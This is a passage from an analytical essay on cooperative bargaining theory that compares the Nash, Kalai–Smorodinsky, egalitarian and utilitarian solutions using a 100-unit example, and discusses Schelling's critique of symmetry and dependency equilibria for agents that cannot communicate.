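The best-known result of this kind is in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986). The paper compares two models of alternating offers, one in which the players are impatient and one in which bargaining may break down. In both, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

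The 100-unit example shows why. Suppose each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance that negotiations end and both agents get nothing. Each agent offers the other just enough that refusing would bring no gain. A proposes to keep 70.1 units, and B proposes to give A 63.1, which is nine-tenths of 70.1. Likewise, A's proposal gives B nine-tenths of the utility that B would get from its own. Moving from B's proposal to A's therefore raises A's utility and lowers B's by the same factor, so both proposals have the same product of gains, and the division with the largest product lies between them. With a 1 per cent risk, the proposals give A 67.0 and 66.3 units. As the risk approaches zero, both amounts approach 66.7.

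The result requires that the utilities in the formula "reflect the incentive to settle". If the agents are worried about breakdown, the utilities must reflect their attitudes to risk, and B's caution gets it fewer units. If they are only impatient, the utilities must reflect how they trade units against delay. Suppose A and B both regard ten units in the next round as worth nine now. B's dislike of gambles then makes no difference, and the limit is 50–50. Both 66.7–33.3 and 50–50 are Nash solutions, but they come from different utilities, so A and B could agree on the formula and still make incompatible demands if they applied it to different utilities.

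The kind of impatience also affects the split. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues show that if both players value units equally but one discounts delay at twice the other's rate, the less patient player gets only a third in the limit. If each player instead loses a fixed number of units per round, the one who loses less takes everything or nearly everything, however small the difference. If they lose the same amount, there are many equilibria, some with delay.

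One can also reach the Nash solution by starting from games in which players can pay each other. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, did this in a series of posts in 2022. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives the result that the Nash solution, the CoCo value and Shapley values are special cases of each other.

The Shapley value divides what a group produces among its members. Each member gets the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Suppose A could earn 60 dollars alone, B could earn 20, and together they could earn 100. A adds 60 if it joins first and 80 if it joins second, so it gets 70, and B gets 30.

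The CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, from the game theorists Adam and Ehud Kalai, splits a two-player game into a cooperative game, in which each player gets half of the total payoff, and a competitive game, in which each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. Suppose Alice would earn $200 selling hot dogs at the beach while Bob earned $50 at the airport. If both went to the beach, Alice would earn $100 and Bob $50. The best total is $250, so each gets $125 in the cooperative game. In the competitive game both would go to the beach, where Alice would be $50 ahead, so she gets $25 more and Bob gets $25 less. They sell in different places and Alice pays Bob $50, which leaves her with $150 and him with $100.

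If both players value money linearly and can pay each other, the Nash solution splits the gain from cooperation equally. In the Shapley example, working together earns them an extra 20 dollars, so A gets 70 and B gets 30, as before. The CoCo value gives the same split if neither player can affect what the other earns alone.

A and B in the 100-unit example have no such currency, but the slope of the Pareto frontier gives an exchange rate between their utilities. At a 50–50 split, moving one unit from A to B lowers A's utility by 1 and raises B's by about 0.0707. At that rate, B's utility of 7.07 is worth 100 units of A's utility, while A has only 50, so splitting the gain equally would require B to compensate A. At 66.7–33.3 the rate is different, and B's utility of 5.77 is worth 66.7, which equals A's utility. This division is the Nash solution, and it is the only one at which neither would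 have to compensate the other.

The three are special cases of a more general solution. Diffractor found it by extending the CoCo value to games without payments, then learned that Harsanyi had published it in 1963 as an extension of the Nash solution.

### How independent the routes are

If people working independently kept finding the same rule, that would be good evidence that other capable agents would find it too. Zeuthen's theory of concessions is probably the best example, since he published it twenty years before Nash's work and so had no formula to aim for. Much of the later work is weaker evidence, because researchers in the Nash program already knew which answer they hoped to reach.

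Some of the routes also use nearly the same reasoning. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of breakdown, each agent's Zeuthen risk limit is also exactly 10 per cent. In Nash's smoothed demand game, each agent weighs a percentage gain in utility against a shared risk of losing everything. The product of the gains is at its maximum when the percentages balance.

Kultti and Vartiainen, in *Von Neumann Morgenstern stable sets, discounting, and Nash bargaining*, use a model in which players do not take turns making offers. One division dominates another if some player would rather have the first a round later than the second now. A set of divisions is stable if no division in it dominates another and every division outside it is dominated by one inside. All stable sets converge to the Nash solution as the rounds get shorter. For two players, though, the ends of the set satisfy the same equations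 as the proposals in Rubinstein's model, so this result adds little independent support.

Other derivations share the assumption of scale invariance. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025), for example, identifies the Nash solution as the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies an axiom based on the CoCo value. Someone who thinks the division should depend on which agent gains more would reject this assumption.

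The attempts at unification also disagree beyond the familiar cases. *Bargaining and Value*, published in *Econometrica*, presents a single bargaining procedure that leads to the Shapley value when players can transfer utility and to the Nash solution in pure bargaining. For games in general, it leads to the Maschler–Owen consistent value, which differs from Harsanyi's solution. This disagreement is not a problem for A and B, but it would be a problem for larger groups whose members can form coalitions.

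Diffractor did not treat the unification as settling the matter. In Harsanyi's solution, players' payoffs depend on how badly they could hurt each other if cooperation failed, and Diffractor went on to look for alternatives that give less weight to threats, including the ROSE value.

The repeated discovery of the Nash solution supports the prediction that agents who think in terms of expected utility, ignore its units and treat the parties alike will probably find it too. That history is weaker evidence that capable agents of any origin would start from those assumptions, or that they would use the solution once they found it.

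### Agents that reason alike

If A and B run the same reasoning, they will reach the same rule whatever its merits, but the rule still has to produce compatible demands when each applies it from its own position. If each concludes "I should demand 60", their demands total 120 units. A rule that gives 60 to the agent with linear utility and 40 to the other would work, and so would one that gives them 70 and 30.

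Treutlein's formal results confirm that similarity alone does little to determine the outcome. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's action is best for it given what that action indicates about the others' actions. Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for everyone is also a dependency equilibrium. One Nash equilibrium of the demand game leaves both agents with nothing, so every division that gives both something is a dependency equilibrium. He notes that the concept alone does not help narrow down what agents should expect of each other.

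Inference is harder for agents who are similar but not identical. Treutlein notes that each must predict what a slightly different reasoner would do in a slightly different situation, while that reasoner is doing the same. An agent cannot first settle its beliefs about the other and then choose, because what it is inclined to choose affects what it should believe. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, said this was related to some of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

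Agents also have less to gain from cooperating when they are less confident in each other. Treutlein models two types of agent with equal resources and square-root utility, and finds that the gains from trade shrink roughly with the square of the probability each type assigns to others being of the other type. Halving that probability cuts the gains to about a quarter. He argues that doubts about whether others are similar enough to cooperate can enter the model in the same way. If so, agents that cooperated only with near-copies would agree on a rule but could lose most of the gains from trade.

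Even similar reasoners can start with different rules. Oesterheld suggested maximising the sum of everyone's utilities after rescaling them to have equal variance. Treutlein rejected this rule because it can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. In his counterexample, one agent loses one unit of utility so that the other can gain three. Each of them proposed a simple rule, and they had similar training. Treutlein's reason was one that others could recognise, which is somewhat encouraging, since capable agents might discard rules in the same way. But they would be agreeing only after an argument, and agents who cannot communicate would each have to work through that argument alone.

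### Simple in which language?

A natural measure of a rule's simplicity is the length of its shortest complete description, but that length depends on the language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same thing provably differ in length by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. That difference is negligible for very long descriptions, but bargaining rules take only a few words to describe, and the translator could be far longer than any of them. Two agents using different languages could therefore rank the rules quite differently.

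At least three rules have short descriptions in ordinary English, and they give different answers in the 100-unit example.

| Rule | A's units | B's units | What the description takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise the product of the gains | 66.7 | 33.3 | Utilities and a disagreement point |
| Give each agent the same fraction of its maximum gain | 61.8 | 38.2 | Utilities, a disagreement point and each agent's maximum |
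| Split the resource equally | 50 | 50 | A resource that both agents can count |

An agent that habitually measures outcomes from 0 for no agreement to 1 for its best possible result could describe the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as "equal scores". One that thinks in logarithms could describe the Nash solution as "the largest sum". On a graph, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point meets the frontier, and the Nash solution is the corner of the largest rectangle that fits beneath the frontier. All of these ways of thinking are reasonable, and it is hard to say which one an unfamiliar mind would use.

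The best reply is that capable agents would know this and look for a rule that stays simple in many languages and works in many situations. This counts against splitting the resource equally. In Treutlein's example of Alice and Bob, spending half of their combined 15 units on each agent's goals would give Alice a utility of 7.5, less than the 10 she gets on her own. The Nash solution leaves both better off, with about 11.3 for Alice and 3.85 for Bob, but so does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so this test doesn't decide between the two leading candidates. With many agents, Treutlein's complaint about contrived axioms favours the Nash solution. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still has a short formula, and agents would have to agree on whether to compare the formulas or the axioms behind them.

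A slight advantage in simplicity would be enough if A and B got nothing unless they named the same rule, because each would want to match the other. Between the two leading candidates, A should then name the Nash solution if it thinks there is at least a 48 per cent chance that B will, and B should name it if it thinks there is at least a 52 per cent chance that A will. In the demand game, however, each agent has a safer option. If A demands 61.8, it succeeds whichever of the two rules B follows, while a demand of 66.7 succeeds only if B follows the Nash solution, so A should demand 66.7 only if it is about 93 per cent sure that B will. Likewise, B should demand 38.2 rather than 33.3 only if it is about 93 per cent sure that A will follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If neither is that confident, A demands 61.8, B demands 33.3, and nearly five units go to nobody. Either could try to claim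 them by anticipating the other's caution, but if both do, they demand 66.7 and 38.2 and get nothing.

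## The case that several solutions are equally defensible

Anyone who accepts Nash's axioms must also accept the Nash solution, but other solutions follow from different axioms in the same way. A solution is therefore not canonical just because it is the only one that satisfies some set of axioms.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes two ways to understand such theorems. Nash meant his rule as a description of what bargainers will do, so an axiom is good if it fits real negotiations. We can also read a rule as advice an arbitrator might give, in which case an axiom is good if we would want the advice to satisfy it. Kıbrıs adds that an axiom need not be desirable in every application. Different rules could then be right for different purposes, and two agents who cannot negotiate would have to know which purpose applied to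 them.

### Monotonicity instead of independence

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms also singles out one rule for two agents. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity and kept Nash's other axioms. According to Kıbrıs, the controversy over whether the options bargainers don't choose are really irrelevant motivated them.

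This example shows the kind of case that troubled them. Suppose two agents can reach any pair of utilities in the region with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The region is symmetric between the agents, so the Nash solution gives each of them 0.75. Now enlarge the region so that its corners are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). For any positive utility the first agent gets, the most the second can get is now higher than before. If the first gets 0.5, for example, it rises from 0.833 to 0.85. Yet the product of the agents' gains is now largest at (1, 0.7), so the second agent's utility under the Nash solution falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

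The monotonicity axiom rules this out. As stated in Vartiainen's *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* (2012), it requires that neither agent lose when the feasible set grows but each agent's best possible outcome stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies this axiom. It is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, where both agents would get their maximum. The ideal point is (1, 1) in both regions, and the solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.769, 0.769), so both agents benefit from the new options.

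The uniqueness proof is as short as Nash's. In the 100-unit example, dividing A's utility by 100 and B's by 10 makes each agent's maximum 1. The line to the ideal point then meets the frontier at (0.618, 0.618), where A gets 61.8 units. A smaller problem with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.618, 0.618) and (1, 0) is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry give each agent 0.618. The original feasible set contains this smaller one and has the same maxima, so by monotonicity neither agent can get less than 0.618. The only feasible outcome that gives both agents that much is (0.618, 0.618).

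Both proofs solve an imaginary symmetric problem and then show that the real problem has the same answer. Nash's proof starts with a triangle larger than the real set of options and removes the extra ones, while this proof starts with a smaller region and adds the missing ones. The two sets of axioms therefore differ on which changes to a problem should leave the answer unchanged.

With three or more agents, the line to the ideal point may meet the boundary where one agent could still gain without any other agent losing. In *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, Imai (1983) proves another uniqueness theorem, for a rule that extends and modifies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for larger groups. The rule makes the smallest of the agents' fractional gains as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. One of Imai's axioms weakens Nash's independence axiom so that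 it applies only when the ideal point is unchanged.

### Are unchosen options irrelevant?

Nash's axiom has a good defence, even in the example that seems to count against it. When the first agent rises above 0.75, the second loses three times as much as the first gains in the smaller region, but only three-tenths as much in the enlarged region. Moving from (0.769, 0.769) to (1, 0.7) gives the first agent 30 per cent more and the second 9 per cent less. The enlargement mainly lets the first agent gain with less loss to the second, and it seems reasonable for a rule to respond to that.

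The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also has an awkward feature. Suppose that A may not receive more than 80 of the 100 units. Neither solution gave A that much, and the Nash solution still gives A 66.7. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on A's best possible outcome, which is now 80 units, so it cuts A's share from 61.8 to 54.2. A could fairly complain about losing more than seven units because of a limit that was above its original share.

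Some people think an agent whose best possible outcome is better should get more, so they will see a solution's sensitivity to that outcome as a virtue. Treutlein disagrees. He thinks fairness between two parties is about splitting the gains equally or according to power, and that an equal split makes sense only when the parties have a common currency.

Vartiainen compares the independence axiom to a standard condition on one person's choices. Someone who orders fish when the menu offers fish, steak and pasta should still order fish if the pasta runs out. Vartiainen also reports the objections that two bargainers are not a single chooser and that an option nobody takes may still matter strategically. He thinks the axiom is particularly appropriate if an arbitrator proposes the solution. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, accepts the axiom as a criterion of rationality for individuals but finds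 it hard to see as a compelling requirement of fair arbitration.

Mariotti favours the Nash solution anyway and derives it without the independence axiom. He uses a fairness test named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. An outcome fails the test if swapping the two agents' utilities in some other feasible outcome would make both agents better off. In the region with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.625, 1) and (1.125, 0), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (0.779, 0.692). It fails because (0.725, 0.8) is also feasible and becomes (0.8, 0.725) after a swap, which gives both agents more. The Nash solution always passes because it maximises the product of the utilities, which a swap doesn't change. Mariotti proves that it is the only scale-invariant solution that always passes.

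These two requirements are somewhat in tension, because the test compares one agent's utility with the other's and a scale-invariant rule ignores such comparisons. Mariotti answers that the comparisons are meaningful but an arbitrator usually can't find out the right scale, so the arbitrator should choose an outcome that would pass the test on any scale. This is a good argument for an arbitrator in that position. But someone who thinks the comparisons are meaningless has no reason to apply the test. Anyone who thinks we can make them has no reason to insist on scale invariance, and without it the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions also pass the test.

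### Solutions that compare utilities

The egalitarian solution is the frontier outcome at which both agents gain equally on some shared scale of utility. Ehud Kalai proposed it in 1977, two years after his paper with Smorodinsky. It satisfies both independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, but gives up scale invariance to do so. It also satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, under which neither agent should lose when the feasible set grows, whether or not the agents' maxima change.

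Its uniqueness theorem replaces scale invariance and independence with this stronger monotonicity. With the original utilities in the 100-unit example, x for A and the square root of 100 − x for B, both agents gain equally at about (9.51, 9.51). If the agents could reach only the square between (0, 0) and that point, efficiency and symmetry would select that point. The actual feasible set contains the square, so strong monotonicity requires that neither agent get less than 9.51, and no other feasible outcome gives both of them that much. Vartiainen considers strong monotonicity too demanding and thinks that, without scale invariance, the solution is hard to justify as an account of behaviour.

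Independence can also lead to the egalitarian solution. Nash's theorem assumes that the agents can use lotteries, which make the feasible set convex. Mariotti points out that the parties may have no way to coordinate on a random event, or may refuse to randomise. If we allow non-convex feasible sets, Nash's four axioms contradict one another. Dropping scale invariance removes the contradiction, and the remaining axioms (efficiency, symmetry and independence) select the egalitarian solution.

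Any feasible set can be combined with its mirror image, in which the agents' utilities are swapped. The combined set looks the same from both sides, so its solution gives both agents the same utility. The best equal-utility outcome was already in the original set, because swapping two equal numbers changes nothing, so removing the added options should not change the solution. Agents who cannot communicate have no coin that both can see, so it is natural to assume that they cannot use joint lotteries. The feasible set in the 100-unit problem is convex even without joint lotteries, but the axioms are supposed to hold across all the problems that such agents might face.

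The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of utilities on a shared scale. Treutlein reviews a theorem of Harsanyi's that supports it. If a compromise utility function ranks one outcome at least as high as another whenever every agent does, it must be a weighted sum of the agents' own utility functions. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't yield a unique division.

Another argument for the utilitarian solution is that agents might prefer it if they chose a rule before knowing their utility functions. Suppose a fair coin will decide which agent has linear utility and which has square-root utility. If they use the Nash solution after the toss, each can expect a utility of 36.2, the average of 66.7 and 5.77. If they instead agree beforehand to maximise the sum of their utilities, the agent with linear utility will get 99.75 units, and each can expect 50.1, so both would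 prefer this agreement. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that, roughly, only rules that maximise a weighted sum of utilities give the same result whether the parties choose before or after they learn which problem they face. This consistency is attractive, but A and B already know which utility function each has, and B would get only a quarter of a unit because of an agreement it never made.

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, notes that utility comparisons may aim at efficiency (the largest total payoff) or at sharing the profit equitably. These aims lead to opposite extremes in the 100-unit example.

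| Rule | A's units | A's units if we multiply B's utility by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Egalitarian | 9.5 | 61.8 |
| Utilitarian | 99.75 | 75 |
| Equal units | 50 | 50 |

The egalitarian solution gives A so little because B's utility can never exceed 10, while A reaches 9.5 with only 9.5 units. The utilitarian solution gives A nearly everything because each unit adds 1 to A's utility, but less than 1 to B's once B has a quarter of a unit.

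Multiplying B's utility by ten doesn't change B's preferences, and it changes only the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions. The egalitarian solution now matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because each agent's maximum is 100. Other multipliers could make either solution give A almost any share. With a multiplier of about 11.5, both give A 66.7 units, the same as the Nash solution, which in this sense reconciles equality with the largest total. But an egalitarian would object that the scale should be based on facts about the agents, not chosen to make two principles agree.

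Equal division of the units is not strictly a bargaining solution, since it depends on the goods as well as the utilities. All the rules that Kıbrıs reviews treat two negotiations alike if they have the same feasible utilities and disagreement point, even if they differ physically. He mentions that this has drawn criticism. Agents who can both see 100 identical units might reasonably question why they should ignore the units.

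An example from Kıbrıs shows why scale invariance matters. The European Union and a country that wants to join are negotiating a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t and the country's is t, so the Nash solution sets the rate at one half. If we double the Union's utility, so that it gains twice as much from a given change in the rate, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay at one half. The egalitarian solution raises the rate to two-thirds to compensate the country, and the utilitarian solution abolishes the tariff. Whether a rule should respond to the doubling depends on whether it reflects a real difference between the parties or only how we wrote down their utilities.

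Mariotti says that an arbitrator who knew that one person gained twice as much from playing the trumpet as another did from playing the drums should take this into account. It seems perverse to ignore such a difference if it is a fact. But agents who cannot negotiate would have to arrive independently at the same scale for comparing their gains. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions need such a scale, so although they may be as morally defensible as their rivals, they are harder for strangers to use. The case that several solutions are equally defensible is most convincing for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which do not need one.

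### Gauthier's rational bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier also hoped to identify a single bargain by reason alone. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to derive morality from what rational individuals would agree to, so he needed to specify how they would share the benefits of cooperation. He proposed minimax relative concession, a variant of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Each party begins by claiming the most it could get. Its relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up, and the rational bargain makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. In the 100-unit example, A would give up 33.3 per cent of its maximum utility under the Nash solution, and B would give up 42.3 per cent. With a 61.8–38.2 division, both give up 38.2 per cent, and any other efficient division would require a larger concession from one of them.

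Zeuthen, whose theory of concessions led to the Nash solution, measured what an agent would lose by accepting the other's current offer against the agent's own current demand. Gauthier measured concessions against the most an agent could have claimed at the start. Both measures are plausible, and it is hard to see how rationality could require one over the other.

Gauthier later restated the principle in terms of gains, and in a 2013 retrospective he called it maximin proportionate gain. It makes the smallest proportion of possible gain that any party receives as large as possible. A party that concedes 38.2 per cent of its possible gain keeps 61.8 per cent, so the restatement does not change the division in this example.

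### What evidential reasoning leaves open

Treutlein's work on dependency equilibria gives little support to the idea that agents could avoid choosing between sets of axioms by treating their own choices as evidence about each other.

A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over what both agents do, in which B's likely demand can vary with A's. A judges each demand by the utility it expects given that it makes that demand, and any demand that A makes with positive probability must do at least as well as every alternative. In a prisoner's dilemma, if the players always make the same choice, each expects the other to cooperate given that it cooperates itself. Mutual cooperation can therefore be a dependency equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

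If A is certain to demand 60, the probability of what B does given that A demands 61 is undefined, because that event has probability zero. The definition therefore uses a sequence of distributions that give every demand a positive probability. These distributions approach the equilibrium as the probability of demands outside it shrinks.

Suppose A and B can each demand any whole number of units from 1 to 100. We can show that 60–40 is a dependency equilibrium by putting nearly all the probability on A demanding 60 and B demanding 40. We spread the small remainder over all the pairs in which A doesn't demand 60, B doesn't demand 40, and at least one of them demands 100. Every such pair adds up to more than 100, which causes breakdown. A therefore expects to get 60 given a demand of 60, and expects breakdown given any other demand. B is in the same position with 40, so neither has a better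 option, and this remains true as the remainder shrinks to zero.

The same construction works for 67–33, 62–38 and 10–90, which are roughly the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian divisions. It also works if both agents demand 30 and leave 40 units unused. That outcome isn't an ordinary equilibrium, because either agent would gain by claiming the spare units. Here A doesn't claim them, because it expects that if it demanded 31, B would be demanding 100. In this game, evidential reasoning therefore allows more outcomes than ordinary equilibrium does.

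Spohn proved a theorem about dependency equilibria for ordinary two-player games, and Treutlein extends it to agents who are unsure of one another's preferences or circumstances. Under the extended theorem, a definite plan of action is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves everyone at least as well off as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium under such uncertainty. Treutlein compares the result to the folk theorems for repeated games, in which the prospect of punishment can support a wide range of agreements. A dependency equilibrium involves no punishment, and each agent keeps to the plan because departing from it would be evidence that the others were departing too.

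In Treutlein's example of Alice and Bob, the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium has each of them spend everything on their own goals. Efficient arrangements that leave neither worse off give Alice a utility from 10 to 12.5, and all of them are dependency equilibria. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions happen to differ by less than 0.01 in Alice's utility, so the choice between them would hardly matter to her, but evidential reasoning does not require her to use either.

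Dependency equilibria do rule out cooperation that leaves players worse off than acting selfishly. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players are each equally likely to have either of two value systems. A cooperative action produces 2 units of utility for each value system, while a selfish action produces 3 for the player's own and none for the other. Even if both players always make the same choice, each can expect 4 from cooperation and 4.5 from selfishness, because half the time the other player shares its values. Cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, though it can be with ten players. When several forms of cooperation would benefit the players, however, the concept does not determine which one they should choose.

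Stronger assumptions about how the agents' choices are linked could narrow the range. The belief that B will demand everything if A demands 61 instead of 60 is contrived, and A might more naturally assume that B will apply whatever rule A applies. But A would then do best to apply the utilitarian solution in the stated units and demand 99.75. If B made the same assumption, it would apply the egalitarian solution and demand 90.5. Their demands would total about 190 units, and both agents would have been wrong about how their choices were linked.

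Equilibrium analysis avoids this outcome by assuming that the agents already share the same beliefs about what each will do. Treutlein calls this assumption too restrictive unless something, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation, could make their beliefs agree.

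## Whether rationality requires treating the parties alike

The uniqueness proofs for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both start from an imaginary symmetric problem, in which the symmetry axiom gives the two agents equal utility. Gauthier's principle also requires equality in symmetric problems. If rational agents could accept an unequal division in a symmetric problem, these arguments would not show that rationality requires any particular division of A and B's 100 units.

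### Names and expectations

The symmetry axiom is easy to confuse with a weaker requirement, which we can call name-independence. Under name-independence, if we swap the labels "A" and "B", the outcome should swap with them. Few people would reject this. The symmetry axiom also implies that a rational agent in a symmetric problem should expect equal treatment.

Suppose that B values every unit equally, as A does. A theory that permits every exact division giving both agents something is name-independent, because it permits 20–80 as well as 80–20. It favours neither agent, but it does not imply that they should expect 50–50.

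Name-independence implies equal treatment if the theory selects a single outcome for each problem and the selection depends only on the feasible utilities and the disagreement point. Swapping the agents in a symmetric problem then gives the same problem, so the selected outcome must stay the same under the swap, which requires the two agents' utilities to be equal. Sugden, replying to the argument from a complete theory of rationality, denies that there must be a single outcome. Schelling objects to symmetry mainly because the selection can depend on other things.

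In his 1953 paper, Nash no longer defended the axiom as an expression of equal bargaining skill. He thought there should be no question of bargaining ability among sufficiently intelligent and rational people, because the term suggests a talent for duping the other party. Under the axiom, then, only differences in the mathematical description of the game matter. This is sensible advice about modelling. If A gets more because it is more patient, we should include its patience in the model. The advice is harder to apply when A gets more only because both agents expect it to, since that expectation is not a trait of either agent.

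### What the other axioms leave open

Suppose we drop symmetry but keep Nash's other axioms, and add individual rationality, which requires that neither agent end up below the disagreement point. The remaining rules each maximise a weighted product, in which A's gain has the exponent w and B's has 1 − w. (At the extremes, where w is 0 or 1, one agent takes everything.)

In the 100-unit example, such a rule chooses x to maximise xʷ × (√(100 − x))¹⁻ʷ. One more unit raises A's utility by a fraction 1/x and lowers B's by a fraction 1/(2(100 − x)). At the maximum, these fractions are equal when weighted by w and 1 − w, so w/x = (1 − w)/(2(100 − x)). A therefore receives 100 × 2w/(1 + w) units.

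| Weight on A's gain | A's units in the example | A's units if B also valued units equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 46.2 | 30 |
| 0.333 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 82.4 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 88.9 | 80 |

Without symmetry, the axioms allow any exact division that gives both agents something, because each such division corresponds to some weight. They still link the answer in one problem to the answer in another. Agents who divide the units 50–50 in the example must give A only 33.3 units if B's utility becomes linear. Symmetry adds only the weight of 0.5, which it sets by fixing the answer in one very simple kind of problem.

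Economists often use unequal weights to represent real differences between the parties. In the alternating-offers model, for example, discounting delay at twice the other player's rate has the same effect as a weight of one third. Rasmusen's model can also represent unequal bargaining strength, which produces an unequal split. *On bargaining position descriptions in non-transferable utility games* (1992) treats the non-symmetric Nash solution as a special case of a rule that also covers almost all the known non-symmetric versions of the Shapley value for games with payments. So a weight of 0.7 is not mathematically unusual. But agents who cannot negotiate face no bargaining delays, so it is much less clear what the weights would measure for them, other than what each expects of the other.

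### Schelling's 80–20 case

Harsanyi thought that equal shares were the obvious outcome when two parties are alike in every respect. As Schelling quotes him, neither party would be prepared to grant the other better terms than the other would grant in return. For example, he thought everyone would expect two firms with the same costs, size, market conditions and so on to agree on equal profits. In a later paper he stated the axiom formally, requiring the formulas for the two parties' payoffs to be identical once we swap the parties' variables. This is name-independence, but he again justified it by how much one rational bargainer can expect another to concede.

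Schelling attacked this reasoning in a 1959 article, *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in Game Theory*, which became an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagined two players, Smith and Jones, who can have $100 as soon as they agree how to divide it. Their utilities are proportional to dollars, and both know this. They readily agree that Smith gets $80 and Jones gets $20, and Schelling then looks for the mistake in their agreement.

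Jones explains that he expected Smith to demand $80 and knew that Smith expected to get it. Smith knew that Jones was ready to accept $20. Each knew that the other knew all this, and all their expectations were correct. If Jones had held out for $50, he would have been wrong about Smith and they would not have agreed. If asked where their expectations came from, they might say that they saw "Smith $80, Jones $20" on a blackboard, or read that two earlier players with similar names had divided the money that way. We may find this odd, but we cannot point to a false belief or a failure to pursue self-interest. We can call Jones irrational only if we have already defined rationality to require equal division.

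Harsanyi might answer that such a case could never arise, because rational players would have no way to coordinate on 80–20. Schelling takes this objection seriously. If the players can divide the money to the nearest cent, there are 9,999 divisions that give both something, and they need a clue to pick the same one. Equality is a very good clue, since only one of those divisions is equal. But the blackboard is also a clue, and his informal experiments suggested that people can use clues of this kind. Which clue prevails in a given setting is an empirical question about the players and their surroundings. Schelling grants that one could perhaps strip a game of everything except its mathematics, leaving the players only symmetry to go on.

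If each player expects the other to choose a 50–50 split, both should choose it, but the same is true of an 80–20 split. Equality is therefore not in itself a reason to choose a split. The reason to accept the symmetry axiom is instead that an equal split may be the easiest one for both players to expect.

Schelling explains the appeal of the Nash solution in the same way. He asks readers who already find it attractive to imagine playing three games. The first is the demand game, and the second is a stricter version in which they get nothing unless their demands land exactly on the Pareto frontier. In the third, they are partners who win identical prizes if they land on the frontier and nothing otherwise. He conjectures that they would choose the Nash solution in all three. Fairness can't be the reason in the third game, because there is nothing to divide. The players need a point that each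 can expect the other to find, and Schelling suspects that this need also makes the solution attractive in bargaining.

Schelling admits that mathematics offers more than one such point. A line at 45 degrees from the origin, which leads to equal utilities, is simpler. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite also proposed a solution that conflicts with Nash's, and Schelling infers that even mathematicians may not share enough of an aesthetic sense to coordinate on one answer. This is a problem for A and B, whose situation is not symmetric. They could both want to treat the parties alike and still disagree about whether this means equal units, equal fractions of their maximum gains, or equal weights in a product.

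### Why symmetrical negotiation ends in silence

The other part of Schelling's article concerns negotiations in which both parties have exactly the same opportunities to make and refuse offers. He argues that these are more like silent bargaining than they seem.

Suppose two players have until midnight to agree, and each keeps a current offer on record. Changing an offer takes at least a little time, so there is a last moment at which either player can start to change theirs. At that moment, neither can see the other's final offer or respond to it later, so they are playing the demand game. Both know this from the start, and either can force the demand game by refusing to agree earlier. If the demand game has a predictable and efficient outcome, neither player can do better by talking. Schelling says the players "really need not show up until 11:59", and adds that they need not show up at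 all.

For agents who cannot communicate, this argument rules out one way of supporting symmetry, which is to have them imagine a perfectly even-handed negotiation and adopt its result. If that negotiation has a deadline, its result depends on what the agents would do without communicating, which is the question it was meant to settle.

The argument also shows that fair rules do not guarantee a good result. Schelling considers players who may keep whatever they have agreed on by midnight. If they demand 65 and 55 per cent of the money, the first gets the 45 per cent that the other has conceded, and the second gets 35. This change might be harmless in a normal negotiation. But when the players cannot communicate, neither gains anything by demanding less than everything, because each player's payoff depends only on what the other concedes. Both therefore demand everything and get nothing, which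 is a perfectly symmetric outcome.

### Harsanyi's reply and its price

Two years after Schelling's article, Harsanyi (1961) defended a stronger idea of rationality in *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games*. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes it as a postulate that rational behaviour in games should depend only on the payoffs. The blackboard does not affect the payoffs, so on this view the players should ignore it.

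The postulate has some merit. Someone choosing between two bets should ignore the colour of the paper they are printed on. If we allow anything to influence the outcome of a game, we can no longer use the theory to advise the players without first studying their culture.

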